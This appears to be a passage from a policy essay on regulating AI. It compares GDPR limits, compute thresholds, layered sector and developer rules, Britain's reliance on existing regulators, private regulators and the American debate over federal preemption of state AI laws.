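The GDPR was written before ChatGPT appeared, and it fits general-purpose models poorly. It requires a company to state a purpose before collecting data, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't list everything people will use it for. If someone exercises the right to erasure, the developer might have to remove the effect of that person's data from the model or delete the model. G'sell (2025), in *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation*, finds that such provisions are difficult or impossible to apply to AI, and that national authorities have diverged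 as a result. Schwartz expected comprehensive laws to become outdated in this way.

Wolff and colleagues nevertheless predicted that regulators might rely on the GDPR and leave the AI Act largely symbolic. To prove a GDPR violation, an authority only has to show that a developer trained a model on personal data without a legal basis, whereas the draft AI Act left companies to define many of their own obligations. They also point out that many of the largest GDPR fines were for data breaches, which were already punishable under the previous law. That evidence comes from a study of fines up to May 2020, and Meta's much larger fines since then concerned its legal basis for advertising and its data transfers. The Commission has begun to use its powers under the AI Act, so the prediction remains open.

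Thresholds based on training compute can also miss capable models. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, supports such thresholds because training compute is relatively easy to measure and correlates strongly with what a given type of model can do, and because a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply with the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024 that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Models of this type give better answers when they have more time to work on them, and a training threshold doesn't count the compute used during that time.

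Even what counts as training is unclear. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to generate artificial training data for it. The model exceeds the American threshold if the law counts both, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26, but not if it counts only the first. Two states with the same number in their statutes could therefore disagree about whether the model is covered. A developer would also have a reason to move its computing into whichever category the law doesn't count, a kind of regulatory arbitrage that privacy law has never had to deal with.

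Legislators can reduce these problems by adding a spending test, as the FRONTIER Act does, and by reviewing the threshold regularly. Duties to report incidents and admit inspectors should also stay useful longer than detailed technical requirements. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that some legal uncertainty is useful, because regulators and companies learn by working out what a general requirement means in practice. That is probably true, but it does little to help small companies that have to comply before the meaning is settled.

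### Four cases under three sets of rules

Under a layered system, developers must test and secure their models, control internal use, report serious incidents and inform the companies that build on their work. One well-staffed agency enforces those duties, and sector regulators decide what is acceptable in medicine, lending and other fields. The table compares this system with each layer on its own.

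| Case | Sector rules only | Horizontal developer rules only | Both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives medical advice | Health regulators can act if the product is a medical device or a hospital supplies it; a general chatbot may fall outside | The developer tests for severe risks, but nobody sets a standard for ordinary medical answers | The health regulator sets the standard and the developer corrects the model, provided that health law covers the advice whoever gives it |
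| A bank builds a credit model on a bought-in model | The bank answers for its lending, but may not know how the underlying model works | The developer documents the model, but nobody checks the loans | The bank answers for its lending and can demand the information it needs |
| A developer uses a model only internally | No sector regulator is responsible | The duties apply if the law covers internal use | The same as under horizontal rules |
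| A criminal uses an agent for a cyberattack | Police pursue the criminal, and regulators check the victim's security if its sector has rules | The developer tests for hacking ability, watches for misuse and reports incidents | Developers and likely victims both take precautions; copies of open-weight models remain hard to control |

Sector rules work best in the bank's case. American law already requires a lender to give reasons when it refuses someone credit, whatever software it used, and examiners visit banks regularly. A general AI agency would be a poor judge of whether a refusal was fair. The developer's duties still help, since a bank can't explain a decision if the developer won't explain the model. But if both companies are responsible, each may blame the other when something goes wrong.

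Layering helps least with the medical chatbot, unless legislators also amend health law. If health law still covers only certain types of supplier, a general chatbot will fall outside it, as ChatGPT Health falls outside HIPAA. A developer's catastrophe plan is no substitute, because one wrong dose falls far short of a catastrophe, even if the model repeats the error in thousands of separate conversations.

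A health regulator may also be as slow to notice a fault in a model as HHS was to notice trackers on hospital websites, so the developer should be required to share test results and incident reports with sector regulators too.

The cyberattack case involves a trade-off that the table leaves out. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) warns that restricting a model's offensive abilities may also weaken useful ones. A model that refuses to look for security flaws is less helpful to a criminal, but also to a hospital trying to find the flaws in its own systems before attackers do.

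### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

The British government has so far kept to sector rules. According to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026), it relies on existing laws and regulators in areas such as data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety. This approach is attractive because these bodies already have powers. For example, an employment tribunal can hear a complaint about a biased recruitment tool before Parliament defines AI.

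Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave another reason in December. Britain depends on advanced systems built in the United States, and he warned that more rules could make them harder to obtain, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*. He also rejected mandatory outside testing before release. The threat is real. Lancieri and colleagues count market withdrawal among a company's possible responses to regulation, and several American companies kept their health assistants out of Britain. But a test before release might cost a developer much less than rebuilding a product around local medical law, so the absence of those assistants is weak evidence that mandatory testing would keep advanced systems out.

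The Commons committee thinks the present arrangement relies too much on developers' goodwill. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models with developers' voluntary cooperation. It is not a regulator, and it can't require access to a model before release or make a company act when the two disagree about a risk. The committee wants specific new laws, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It also wants the government to explain how these would fit together, which is sensible given how much trouble overlapping privacy laws have caused.

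The government seems to accept part of the criticism. In September, a spokesperson said the government should not assume the existing framework would always be enough. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) reports that in October the government proposed a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Yet it still puts international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, and plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek common standards (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Lancieri and colleagues expect countries to cooperate only selectively, so Britain could wait a long time for such an agreement.

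### Regulating the company

Supporters of horizontal rules disagree about what the rules should attach to. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company, not the model or its uses. The law would cover any developer whose yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount. American law already regulates banks and insurers at the company level, partly because their products change faster than legislators can describe them. This approach would also cover conduct not tied to any one model, such as how a developer protects its algorithmic secrets or watches for sabotage by its staff.

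This looks uncomfortably like HIPAA, which also binds a type of organisation. The resemblance matters less while a handful of companies build all the most dangerous models, but it will matter more as the same abilities spread. Ball estimates that an expensive ability will cost about a tenth as much within a year. A law that covers only the biggest spenders may therefore control a new danger for a year or so before smaller companies can reproduce it.

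Ball accepts this, and values frontier regulation partly because it gives a preview of what many more people will soon be able to do. A year's warning would be valuable if governments used it, for instance to help hospitals fix their software, but what happened to HHS's report on health apps gives little reason to expect that they would.

### Private regulators

Ball would leave much of the checking to private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that met a body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by users who misused their models. Ball distrusts a central public regulator for two reasons. Doctors, lawyers and other professions could lobby it to hold back AI that competes with them, and Congress might underfund it, as Ball says it has done to the office that enforces export controls on AI chips. The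 concern about funding applies well to the HHS privacy office.

An earlier, stricter proposal, Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets*, would require companies to buy oversight from a government-licensed private regulator. They want elected governments to keep making the decisions about values while private regulators supply technical skill that governments lack.

A third version is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes binding rules for its members. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American securities brokers, as a system that keeps pace with its industry. An article in Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering such a body for AI. All frontier developers would have to follow its rules, but they could appeal to a supervising agency and then to federal court.

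Private regulators share a weakness with the auditors in Illinois's new law, because developers choose and pay both. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble unless a public agency sets minimum standards and can revoke their licences. Ball includes safeguards against this, but shielding developers from lawsuits has a further drawback, since private suits achieved so much under Illinois's biometric law. A government that gave up such suits would need to be confident in the private bodies replacing them. A partial shield might be reasonable, but a voluntary scheme with a generous shield could leave developers less accountable than they are now.

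### State experiments and a national rule

Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that three people with different interests in state AI laws debated them in Washington on 1 December 2026. Doug Fiefia is a Republican state representative in Utah. Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, and Alan Butler heads the privacy group EPIC. All three thought AI needed more oversight.

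Fiefia argued that states had acted because Congress had not, and that their experiments give federal legislators something to build on. His own bill would require developers to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He withdrew it earlier this year and plans to reintroduce it. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, while states kept authority over matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He objected to a three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". (Keith places the ban in the "Frontier AI Act", but the three-year limit matches June's Great American AI Act.)

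Schruers wanted one national standard but said that preemption "for its own sake" was not the aim. He worried that states would define AI products differently and that small companies would leave states where compliance cost too much. His example was laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do so. The difficulty is real, but it comes from a conflict between child protection and privacy that Congress could easily write into a national law too. His complaint is also weaker for frontier developers than for small businesses, because the three state frontier laws are so similar and apply mainly to very large companies.

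Butler wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. Ordinary preemption would then remove only the state rules that directly conflict with federal law. Most federal privacy statutes set a similar floor. Schruers would not get a single standard, because states could still add duties, but a strong enough federal law would give them less reason to do so.

Bullock's position on preemption is close to Fiefia's, though he puts more weight on federal power. He thinks only the federal government has the staff and experience to run a complicated inspection system, and that it needs to start building that capacity before an emergency. He would let Congress displace state laws one issue at a time, and only where it replaces them with something equivalent. His main fear about a broad ban on state laws is that it would block the stronger laws states might pass in 2027, 2028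 and 2029, as the risks become harder to deny. The privacy record supports that fear, though it also suggests that each new state law makes a federal bargain harder to reach.

The panel also discussed audits. Fiefia said that Utah's legislators were considering whether to make them mandatory, and how to avoid conflicts of interest when companies pick and pay their own auditors. Butler doubted that existing federal agencies had the expertise and coordination to oversee AI. Schruers, who represented the industry, wanted legislators to decide first what an audit should measure, perhaps by borrowing from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. The industry's critics also need an agreed standard, because without one an auditor can do little more than confirm that a developer followed its own plan.
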